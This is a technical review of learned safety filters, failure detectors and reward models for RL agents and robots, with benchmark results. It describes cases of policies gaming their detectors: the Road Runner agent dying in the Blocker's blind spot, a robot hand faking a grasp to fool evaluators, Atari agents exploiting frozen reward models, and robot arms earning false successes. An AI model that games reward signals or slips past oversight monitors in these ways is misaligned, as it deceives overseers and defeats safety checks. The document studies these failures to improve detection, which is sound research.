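Labeling an accident does not identify which earlier states were dangerous. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) infer this only from how soon the accident followed each state. They wanted to stop agents from repeating old mistakes. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its recent experience contains no examples of one, so the network that estimates future reward gradually forgets the danger and the agent repeats the mistake.

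Their solution is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the software puts the last k states before it into a permanent store of danger states and the earlier states of that episode into a store of safe ones. The fear model, F, learns to tell the two apart from equal numbers of each. Its output then lowers the target for the agent's estimate of future reward:

target = reward + best estimated future reward − λF(next state)

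In the Atari games, losing a life counted as a catastrophe. The agents earned more reward in Seaquest and Asteroids, and in Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. On simpler test problems, they learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely.

If k is too small, the fear model recognises only states where the catastrophe is already unavoidable, and Lipton and colleagues found that the method then seemed not to help. A fixed k also mislabels mistakes made more than k steps before a catastrophe. If k is 10 and the fatal mistake came 20 steps before the crash, the mistake is stored as safe. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) extends the idea with a memory module that deters an agent from bad endings after only a few examples, including endings that the agent's observations do not clearly describe.

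Constraints can also come from demonstrations. If skilled operators never take an obvious shortcut, there may be an unstated rule against it, or they may never have needed to go that way. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a crude version of this inference, which counts anything too unlike the safe examples as a failure. For a simulated car that had only driven in the safe part of a map, the resulting detector was right about 94 per cent of the time, averaged over safe and unsafe states. On a harder task, where a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, a detector trained only on successes reduced failures from 41 per cent to 28 per cent. Successful demonstrations do not show which unfamiliar actions are harmful.

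Human feedback provides a more direct label, but only for dangers that the person recognises. The Blocker, for example, is trained to imitate a person watching for catastrophes. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the constraint while the robot is in use. It counts a state as a failure if its similarity to a specified state exceeds a calibrated threshold, so it would miss a hazard that the model represents as dissimilar.

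Dead ends are harder to label because nothing has gone wrong yet. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is still undamaged. Seo and colleagues handle such states with a safety value, V. Leaving out the discount, it satisfies

V = min{margin now, V after the best available action}

The margin is positive in a safe state and negative in a failed one. If the car has a margin of +1 but every action leads to a crash with a margin of −1, then V is −1. A negative V therefore marks states where failure is unavoidable. The safety critic's score instead depends on what the current policy would do. If braking would save the car but the policy never brakes, the critic's risk estimate is high while V stays positive. However, V is accurate only if the network correctly evaluates the best action, and an error about a single action can make an unavoidable failure look avoidable.

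Irreversibility covers more than danger, since a robot can be safe and still unable to retrieve an object it has dropped. *Leave no Trace* tests for irreversibility by estimating how well a return to the starting state would go, but the estimate depends on the return policy's skill, so an unskilled policy causes false alarms. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that requiring a full return can be impractical or inefficient, so their recovery policy only heads for a nearby safe state.

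### Safety filters inside learned world models

Recent systems predict violations from camera images using a world model, a simulator learned from recordings. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, or latent, and another network predicts how an action will change it. A failure classifier, trained on labelled recordings, predicts whether a latent represents a failure. The system can then learn a safety value and a fallback policy entirely from predicted futures, without causing real accidents. The filter allows an action if its predicted value stays above a threshold, and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. Most of the experiments below put a filter around a fixed policy, a planner or recorded movements. They show which hazards the filter misses, but not how a policy trained with the filter in place would respond to those misses.

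The world model is least reliable in situations that its training data does not cover. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that has to avoid two areas, but the training data never shows it entering one of them. When they simulated driving into that area, the model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. The failure classifier may classify the predicted scene correctly and still miss the hazard, because the prediction is wrong.

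Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent and also treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. The recordings came with labels for known failures, and UNISafe used disagreement in place of the missing labels. On the block-pulling task, the arm failed in 30 per cent of 1,000 trials with an ordinary filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. However, UNISafe intervened about five times as often, and the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent.

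Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low, so UNISafe treated the situation as familiar, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible next latents and uses the lowest safety value among them. In the slippery patch, this triggered the fallback early enough to steer the car away.

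They also replayed recorded throws on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to toss a tomato into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. When something suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter rescued many of the throws that would have failed. When the world model received delayed images, the best existing filter rescued half as many throws as the new one. The new filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction turns out to be wrong, so it cannot help when the accident is the first sign of an error. It also leaves the failure classifier unchanged, so if an outcome was never labelled as a failure in the recordings, predicting it accurately will not trigger the filter.

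Sometimes the camera images lack the information needed to detect a violation. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. An infrared camera provided good labels, marking a violation whenever the wax averaged more than 72 degrees Celsius. But a filter that received only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also received the infrared images prevented it every time.

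A simple classifier using the colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, but only 63 per cent when Kim and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe examples equally, so the overall accuracy partly hid the problem. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice, and more than five visible grains counted as a spill. The colour images showed spills clearly once they happened, but not whether the bottle was full. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the model had predicted a less than 20 per cent chance of one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once. Using the extra sensors during training also made the robot safer when it later had only colour images, though more cautious.

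Information can also be present in the image and still not reach the filter. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, placed a block at random in a simulated maze through which a planner steered a ball. The camera showed the block, but the world model's encoder, which had learned only to predict motion, discarded it. They compared this encoder with one trained on motion and safety labels together, and with a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone. They set every filter's threshold so that it would wrongly accept about 2 per cent of all hazardous actions:

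| Encoder used by the filter | Hazards caused by the block that it accepted | Safe actions that it refused | Reachable goals that the planner reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model only | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2 per cent target because most hazards involved walls, which it could avoid using the ball's position and speed. Its error rate for the block was more than seven times as high. It was also needlessly cautious elsewhere, because it could not distinguish a blocked path from an open one. Mootz and colleagues tested the filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the separate encoder's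 filter classified both correctly in 86 per cent of pairs.

The label in this experiment marked contact with a wall or the block, either during a burst of five pushes or while the ball braked afterwards. An action therefore counted as hazardous if braking could not prevent a collision, even if swerving could. All the encoders and classifiers learned from an earlier version of the label that ignored contact during the pushes. Mootz and colleagues corrected the label before setting the thresholds and testing the filters. They set the thresholds using hazards from random actions, so the 2 per cent figure may not hold for actions that a planner or a trained policy would choose.

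## How well do current detectors judge the failures that policies produce?

The simplest way to test a detector is to give it recordings of attempts with known outcomes. The robots in such recordings did not train against the detector, so the results measure its accuracy before any exploitation. Many of these tests report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector identifies correctly. A detector that always outputs "success" scores 50 per cent, however common failures are.

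*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 attempts collected from 14 public sources. Slightly more than half of the attempts were failures, and three-quarters of those happened naturally. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, so it was wrong about roughly one attempt in four. The larger RoboReward model scored 62 per cent.

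The models' accuracy depended more on what they had to see than on the robot or the type of task. The best models were usually right when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made proper contact. No model scored above 60 per cent on one set of precise assembly tasks. The difference between a peg fully in its hole and one that has stopped just short may take up only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the part that determined the outcome raised Gemini's average by about two points, but it still scored only 59 per cent on assembly.

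Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the second-best model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to default to success when the evidence was ambiguous. They did not establish whether the other models do the same. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything. If the detector's output is used as a reward, a bias towards success is worse, because it rewards the policy for failed attempts.

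Detectors can be much more accurate on robots that appear in their training data. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 52,600 episodes to estimate the probability that an attempt succeeded. Its balanced accuracy was 95 per cent on new recordings of a robot model from its training data. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it was 78 per cent, slightly below the 79 per cent achieved by the model that Chen had started from. The average gap between the predicted and actual success rates also rose from about 3 percentage points to about 15, often because the predictions were too low.

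Some attempts may be impossible to judge from the video. Chen had a person label 200 clips from public datasets, and for 65 of them the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev correctly judged 93 per cent of the other 135, and the best general-purpose models did about equally well. That figure excludes the 65 unclear clips, but a detector would still have to score attempts like these during training.

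Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings, using the same five grades as RoboReward. The best was their own larger model, which was off by an average of 0.67 of a grade. Its average error ranged from 0.1 on one dataset to 1.4 on another, where two arms handled a towel. Individual errors can be much larger than a model's average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by an average of 0.91 of a grade, but it gave the top grade to a robot that had failed to grip a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video, its output wrongly described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

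On this benchmark, RoboReward's average error was a quarter lower than that of the general model it was built from. But in FailBench, the detectors trained specially on robot failures did worse than the models they were built from. A likely reason is that most of the failures in RoboReward's benchmark came from altering successful demonstrations, which is also how Lee and colleagues made most of the failures in its training data. FailBench drew on many independent collections, so training on one group's method of making failures probably helped less.

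### Scores that rise with time

A detector may have to score progress during an attempt as well as judge the finished one. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score progress against human judgements of real robot runs. GVL prompts a general model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate progress in each frame, while ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine are trained reward models. The runs came from RoboArena, where people watch several policies attempt the same task and score each run from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over a run and checked how often the totals ranked two runs in the same order as the person had.

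The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs when the task was picking up and placing an object. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52 and 62 per cent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Adding up the scores favours longer runs, so some of the disagreement may come from the totals rather than the scores themselves.

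The scores within individual runs are harder to excuse. In one run, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models' scores kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND rose during the spill. Tian and colleagues argue that the models' lack of touch and force readings cannot fully explain these errors, because people can judge the runs accurately without such readings.

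Value-order correlation, a common test of progress models, would not reveal this problem. It measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames, usually in recordings of successful attempts, and it equals 1 when the scores rise steadily from beginning to end. A good progress model should give higher scores to later frames of a successful attempt, but a program can do the same by ignoring the video and outputting the fraction of the recording that has passed. Liang and colleagues tested this program, and its value-order correlation was 1.0, higher than that of any real model. Because it ignores the video, it would also give a full score to a robot that poured every nut onto the floor.

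### When appearance and outcome come apart

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test whether models track progress on the task rather than elapsed time. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the failures are ones that policies produce. Annotators marked when the robot met a requirement, failed to meet it or undid it, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when progress is lost. The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

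The benchmark includes four groups of videos, called contrast suites. In each, a sign that usually accompanies success is present without the success itself, or the camera misses the part that matters. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators on an example from each suite:

| Contrast suite | Example | Scores from nine evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but doesn't water the plant | Six stayed level or rose after the motion |
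| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Only one ended near zero |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Five fell almost to zero, but two ended higher than before |
| Decisive view hidden | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, out of its wrist camera's view | Most ended far lower from the wrist camera than from the front camera |

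Across the whole benchmark, the best evaluators ranked finished attempts well. Using GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores to choose the most complete attempt at a task gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. Of the tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest, all were full successes, compared with 93 per cent for RoboReward and 47 per cent for a random selection.

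Other evaluators did badly even at scoring failures below successes. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the first two suites and counted how many scored at least as high as a typical full success at the same task. Robometer scored 9 per cent of the failures that high, while VLAC-Cut, a reward model whose training data included failures and recoveries, did so for 50 per cent.

Following progress during an attempt was much harder. The next table covers one-second steps in which the reference score changed. The score fell in about 10 per cent of these steps, so if a model predicted falls at random, about 10 per cent of those predictions would be right.

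| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0% | None predicted |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring all frames together | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 49% | 15% |

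GPT-6.1 Sol rarely raised a false alarm but missed three-quarters of the falls. Robo-Dopamine caught about half, but most of its warnings were false. RoboReward had a high value-order correlation but detected almost none of the falls. Many evaluators seemed to base their scores on elapsed time. Robometer's scores matched elapsed time better than they matched the reference score in 75 per cent of the 131 attempts where progress reversed or stopped short of completion.

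These figures make some evaluators look worse than they are. RoboReward is designed to grade finished attempts, and its five grades are too coarse to register most small changes. Robometer scored only eight frames per video, and the scores in between were interpolated, so it could easily miss a brief setback. About half of the falls also depend on a labelling rule, under which the reference score rises temporarily while the robot is attempting something and drops again if the attempt fails, even if nothing the robot had already achieved was undone.

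Detection rates still clearly depended on the cause of the fall. When general-purpose models scored all the frames together, they detected 12 to 39 per cent of falls caused by a dropped object or a bad release, but at most 6 per cent of those caused by putting an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, but a model has to check the basket against the instruction to recognise that a neat placement in the wrong one isn't progress. Robometer detected 55 per cent of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved, but these falls came from only seven attempts.

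Missing evidence is a separate problem. More than a third of the videos did not fully show what a person would need to see to judge the task, and none of the 27 evaluators had a way to report this. Liang and colleagues took pairs of frames from 22 videos that showed nothing relevant and asked seven general-purpose models whether the later frame showed the task closer to completion. Six of the models chose "closer" for between 55 and 99 per cent of the pairs. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further", so no model could give the correct answer, that the frames did not show enough to tell. When the models scored all the frames on a scale from 0 to 100, their scores hardly changed.

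An unchanged score is more sensible than one that rises without real progress, but it could mean either that the robot failed or that the camera missed its success. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the bottle-opener attempt 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. If the reward came from the wrist camera, the robot would get almost none for a real success. More cameras can help. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, it recognised both rises and falls better with three views of the same attempt.

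### Why training on successes causes these errors

As time passes in a recording of a successful attempt, the gripper moves in the expected way, the object gets closer to its destination, and the task gets closer to completion. A model that learns mostly from such recordings can predict their scores from any of these signs, and elapsed time is often the easiest to use.

ReWiND explicitly ties its target scores to time. Frame t of a demonstration with T frames has a target score of t/T, so the frame at seven seconds in a ten-second demonstration has a target of 0.7. Successful demonstrations don't show what the score should be if the robot drops the object at that point. ReWiND also trains on artificial failures, including videos that run forwards and then rewind. The rewound videos teach the model to lower its score when a video plays backwards, but Liang and colleagues point out that a real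 drop happens forwards in time.

RoboReward's artificial failures, which are shortened or relabelled demonstrations, also leave out real mistakes, such as letting go of a peg too early. Lee and colleagues found that training on these examples reduced the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the full benchmark from 1.45 grades to 0.85. On the RoboArena recordings, whose failures are natural, the error was about 0.80 with or without them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs the artificial failures because RoboArena covers only one type of robot. That may be right, but the improvement came on test examples made the same way as the added training examples, so it doesn't show that the model became better at recognising natural failures on other robots.

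Real failures are scarce because collecting them takes robot time and can damage equipment. Many datasets are also made to teach robots by imitation, so their creators remove the failures. Tian and colleagues argue that laboratories should keep and release failures, and found that GVL agreed with people more often when its prompt included videos of real ones. But the shortage of robot failures cannot be the whole reason detectors miss losses of progress, because general-purpose models learn from far more than robot demonstrations and also miss most of them.

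### Filtering and shaping

A detector with these weaknesses can still be useful, depending on how its scores are used. One use is filtering, which means scoring a set of recorded attempts and keeping the best, for example as training data. Another is shaping, which means rewarding a policy for progress at each step while it learns.

Filtering requires only that good attempts end with higher scores than bad ones. Robometer ranked attempts very well in RRM-Bench-1K, where the tenth it scored highest contained no failures. Yet in the steps where the robot lost progress, Robometer's score rose 74 per cent of the time. This doesn't harm a filter that uses only the final score, but if the score were used for shaping, it would reward the robot for many of the actions that set it back.

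Even a reward given only at the end can require more than a good ranking. In Chen's tests on unfamiliar robots, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 82 per cent of the time. But when Chen counted every score above 0.5 as a success, its balanced accuracy was only 60 per cent. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring tenth doesn't need a fixed cut-off, but a 0/1 reward does, and the right cut-off may differ between robots.

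Shaping also needs early and frequent verdicts. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about 150 methods of checking robot behaviour, partly by the resources each verdict requires, how early it arrives and how often it can be requested. A person can sort a few hundred recordings but cannot score every step of a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

Filtering and shaping differ most in what happens after the detector makes a mistake. A filter works on existing recordings, so a misjudged failure adds one bad example to the filtered set. In shaping, the policy changes in response to the score, so the misjudged behaviour can become more common in the next round of attempts. Liang and colleagues conclude that a detector needs to be more accurate the more optimisation pressure a use puts on it, and find that no evaluator they tested is good enough for shaping. Filtering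 can also create this pressure if a policy repeatedly trains on the attempts that passed and then produces the next set.

A single reward at the end of each attempt falls between the two. It uses the detector to judge finished attempts, which is usually what it does best, but the policy still learns from the detector's mistakes. RoboReward improved two real robot policies this way. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. Accuracy on recordings is therefore useful for choosing a detector, but it is a poor predictor of which of the detector's errors a policy will find. For example, when Luo and colleagues trained policies against Robometer, successes increased, but so did failures involving the wrong object.

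## What have policies done to exploit their detectors?

The best-documented case involves the Blocker, the hazard detector that learned to imitate a person watching an agent play video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a game without ever causing a catastrophe, even early in training. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they chose an outcome to count as one in each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

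For about 4.5 hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down version of the game and stopped each catastrophic action before it took effect. The software recorded every screen, the agent's proposed action, and whether the researcher blocked it. Saunders and colleagues trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on these records. The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The team could keep misses rare by starting with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it only far enough for the agent to learn.

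Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed.

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment on the first level repeats part of it and earns more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Other researchers had already seen agents exploit this. The game's score therefore rewards dying, which the Blocker was supposed to prevent, and any death that the Blocker missed would bring the extra points without the penalty.

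Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed until it almost matched that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues saw in videos that the Blocker still prevented the usual way of dying, but the agent now ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. They suspect that the Blocker missed these deaths because the bird looks different at the top of the screen than it does elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier Blocker.

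The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames that they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again:

| Road Runner agent | Average deaths per frame | Equivalent to one death every |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

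The early Blocker's average looks better than its final performance because deaths were rare at first and common later. A test that stopped before 16 million frames would have almost entirely missed the problem.

The correction took only twenty minutes and produced a twentyfold improvement. The reason it worked is less clear, because Saunders and colleagues do not say whether the mislabelled frames showed the top of the screen. Retraining also produces a network with somewhat different errors, so the old blind spot might have disappeared partly by luck. The new Blocker still let some deaths through, and the agent might have found another blind spot in a longer run.

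The death rate had also spiked a few times before the agent found the corner. The Blocker was missing hazards during these spikes, but Saunders and colleagues do not count the spikes as exploits, because the agent's reward fell whenever deaths rose.

### Why the Pong Blocker held

To test the Pong Blocker under harder conditions than in normal use, Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with different network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered Pong.

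The catastrophe is easier to recognise in Pong than in Road Runner. In Pong, it depends on the height of a single paddle, and the Blocker learned to recognise it from only 120 labelled catastrophes. In Road Runner, the bird can die in many places on a scrolling screen, so the training frames might miss many more scenes.

The incentives also differed, since Road Runner rewards an agent for dying at the right time, whereas ordinary Pong gives no points for moving to the bottom of the screen. Even the agent that sought out catastrophes seems to have been rewarded for them only in its earlier training, before the Blocker was in place. It still tended strongly to enter the zone at first, but finding a gap in the Blocker would no longer have earned it extra reward. The test therefore shows that the Blocker could handle unfamiliar and hostile behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what would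 happen if millions of frames of training rewarded every miss.

I expect the simplicity of the catastrophe to matter more, but the two games differ in both respects, so we can't tell from these experiments. A better test would keep rewarding the Pong agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was running.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

A detector can also inherit a mistake from people who, unlike the person who taught the Blocker, cannot see what is happening. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents in simulators without giving them the task's true reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, where a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores. The policy trained on those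 scores while the person kept comparing new clips.

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A later post, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explains that the human evaluator saw the scene from one angle and could not tell whether the hand was around the ball or in front of it.

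In this case the evaluators were deceived, and the reward model reproduced their mistake. If evaluators prefer clips of a fake grasp, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give the fake grasp a high score. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the error. OpenAI therefore added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier for the evaluators to judge. The post says this dealt with the problem, but it gives no success rates from before or after and does not explain how the researchers discovered that the grasps were fake.

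OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators", but the robot could have learned this one without knowing that anyone was watching. Putting a hand in front of a ball is much easier than grasping it, so the robot probably did it by accident early in training, and the evaluators' choices would then have reinforced it.

### Reward models that stopped learning

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives clearer evidence of a policy exploiting the reward model itself. Its experiments used the same kind of clip comparisons in nine games and added demonstrations by an expert player. In most runs, a program made the comparisons according to the game's true score, so human mistakes could not explain those results. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, and the researchers used the game score to measure the agent's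 actual performance.

Ibarz and colleagues normally collected new comparisons as the agent trained. To test the reward models, they took one from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, even though having a fully trained reward model from the beginning should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the reward model's score kept rising as the game score collapsed. The published curves show only one run for each game, but the gap between the two scores is very large.

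*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes what two of these agents did. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent was supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect, but it walked back and forth underneath. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the reward model also rewarded nearly catching the suspect.

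Both errors are partly about timing. Suppose the agent collects the key near the end of a 25-step clip. The reward model can predict that this clip will win by rewarding either the key or the steps on the ladder just before it. The difference hardly matters in normal play, where the agent goes on to collect the key, but an agent that stops on the ladder can collect the early reward repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they connect this imprecise timing to the exploits.

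A simple example from Marklund and colleagues shows how little misplaced credit this takes. An agent spends an average of 15 steps waiting, passes through an intermediate state that costs 1 point, reaches a goal worth 20, and then starts again. Its true reward averages (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.1 points per step. Suppose the learned reward instead gives 2 points for the intermediate state. Completing the cycle then earns an average of (20 + 2)/17, or about 1.3 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 2 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result. The ladder is similar, because the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely but cannot keep collecting the same key.

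Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation when they kept collecting comparisons during training. Once an exploit became common, clips of it appeared in new comparisons and lost, so it stopped earning a high learned reward. In some runs the game score still fell temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had seen a related problem in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of what the game score rewards, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, playing extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

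In Pong and Breakout, the human comparing clips cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Unlike the evaluators of the robot hand, who could not see that the grasp was fake, this person could see everything but rewarded a step towards the goal more than the goal itself.

### False successes on a real robot arm

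The *Robometer* paper compares its reward model with the four-billion-parameter version of RoboReward by using each to train a real robot arm. The arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The researchers kept that policy fixed and trained a smaller one for about 40 minutes to steer it.

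At each step, the robot's reward was the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, minus 1. When the reward model signalled success, the attempt ended, with no deduction on that step. A false success could therefore raise the robot's total reward by ending the attempt early. If the score were 0.5 throughout, an attempt that ran to the 240-step limit would total −120 before discounting. One that ended in a false success at step 40 would total −19, even though the bowl had not reached the table.

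RoboReward often gave its top grade when the arm moved some other object. The researchers checked the success verdicts from training against what the robot had really done, then tested each policy 20 times:

| Reward model | Correct success verdicts | False success verdicts | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

About seven out of eight of RoboReward's success verdicts were wrong, yet the policy trained with it still improved from 20 to 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that the false verdicts reinforced incorrect behaviour, which is likely given how the reward worked. But the table only gives the detector's total errors over all of training. It does not show whether the arm picked up the wrong object more often by the end, so by itself it is better evidence of detector error than of exploitation.

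A longer task gives stronger evidence. The robot had to put a piece of corn in a pot in the dish rack, then put the lid on. The starting policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave these failures full marks. A false success also moved the robot on to the next stage, where the deduction per step fell from 2 points to 1. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn into different parts of the rack, and its success rate was still 20 per cent. The same starting policy reached 70 per cent with Robometer, so the task was learnable, and RoboReward's errors are the most likely reason that the policy didn't improve. However, the robot already tended to miss the pot before this training, and the paper does not report how much more often it did so afterwards.

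The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to RoboReward. Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished attempts, but here it had to judge attempts still in progress, and the researchers were comparing it with their own model. Luo and colleagues later tested the larger RoboReward model in simulation and added the missing control, which was the same training with the simulator's true signal. Training with RoboReward made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, while training with the true signal left that error almost unchanged, so the increase came from the reward model and not from training itself.

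### Safety critics and learned cost models

There appear to be few clear published cases of a policy exploiting a safety critic or a learned cost model. The Road Runner Blocker is the closest example, but it assessed immediate danger, not the risk of a later violation.

There is better evidence that safety critics make the kind of error a policy could exploit. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a critic that estimates how many steps a backup policy would need to reach a safe region. Once the agent can no longer avoid a mistake, the correct answer is infinite. But a neural network's output changes smoothly between similar inputs, so the critic gives a state just past that point a score close to those of nearby safe states. The agent then continues its task when the backup policy should have taken over.

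This explains how a critic can miss a hazard, but not whether training makes the policy more likely to encounter it. That is also unclear for the real arm in the Recovery RL experiments, where every violation happened while the critic rated the arm's actions as safe enough. If the policy were exploiting the critic, such violations would become more common as the policy learned, but a final count can't show whether they did.

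The shortage of cases may partly reflect how researchers measure safety. A total count of violations combines missed hazards with late warnings and failed recoveries. Many safety critics also keep learning during training, with labels from a simulator or a sensor that detects actual violations. A missed hazard becomes a training example as soon as it causes an accident. The Road Runner Blocker stopped learning once it took over from the person, so its mistakes weren't corrected this way. A safety critic that also stops learning, or that gets its violation labels from another learned detector, could be just as vulnerable.

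Safety filters that rely on a learned simulator also raise a theoretical concern. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds that when the set of possible policies is rich enough, some exploitation of an imperfect model is unavoidable. Under a looser definition of exploitation that tolerates some errors, it finds conditions that rule exploitation out. It adds that small, rare errors are unlikely to be a serious safety problem in practice. The theory does not establish how often training leads policies to exploit such errors.

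### Other reasons for failure

A robot that fails after training, like those that Singh and colleagues trained against fixed classifiers, may have exploited its detector or failed for another reason. Comparing the detector's score with the ground-truth score helps to tell which. The clearest sign of exploitation is that the detector's score rises while the ground-truth score falls, as happened in the Atari games with frozen reward models. If both scores stay low, the agent has probably failed to learn.

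*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes two problems with learned rewards. In "reward delusions", a reward model gives high scores in situations its labels did not cover, and a policy can exploit those scores. The opposite problem, rewards that are too low, occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where a detector learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for resembling the expert. As the agent improves, the two become harder to tell apart, and the detector may start to rely on something irrelevant, such as the lighting. It then gives low rewards whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing useful to learn from.

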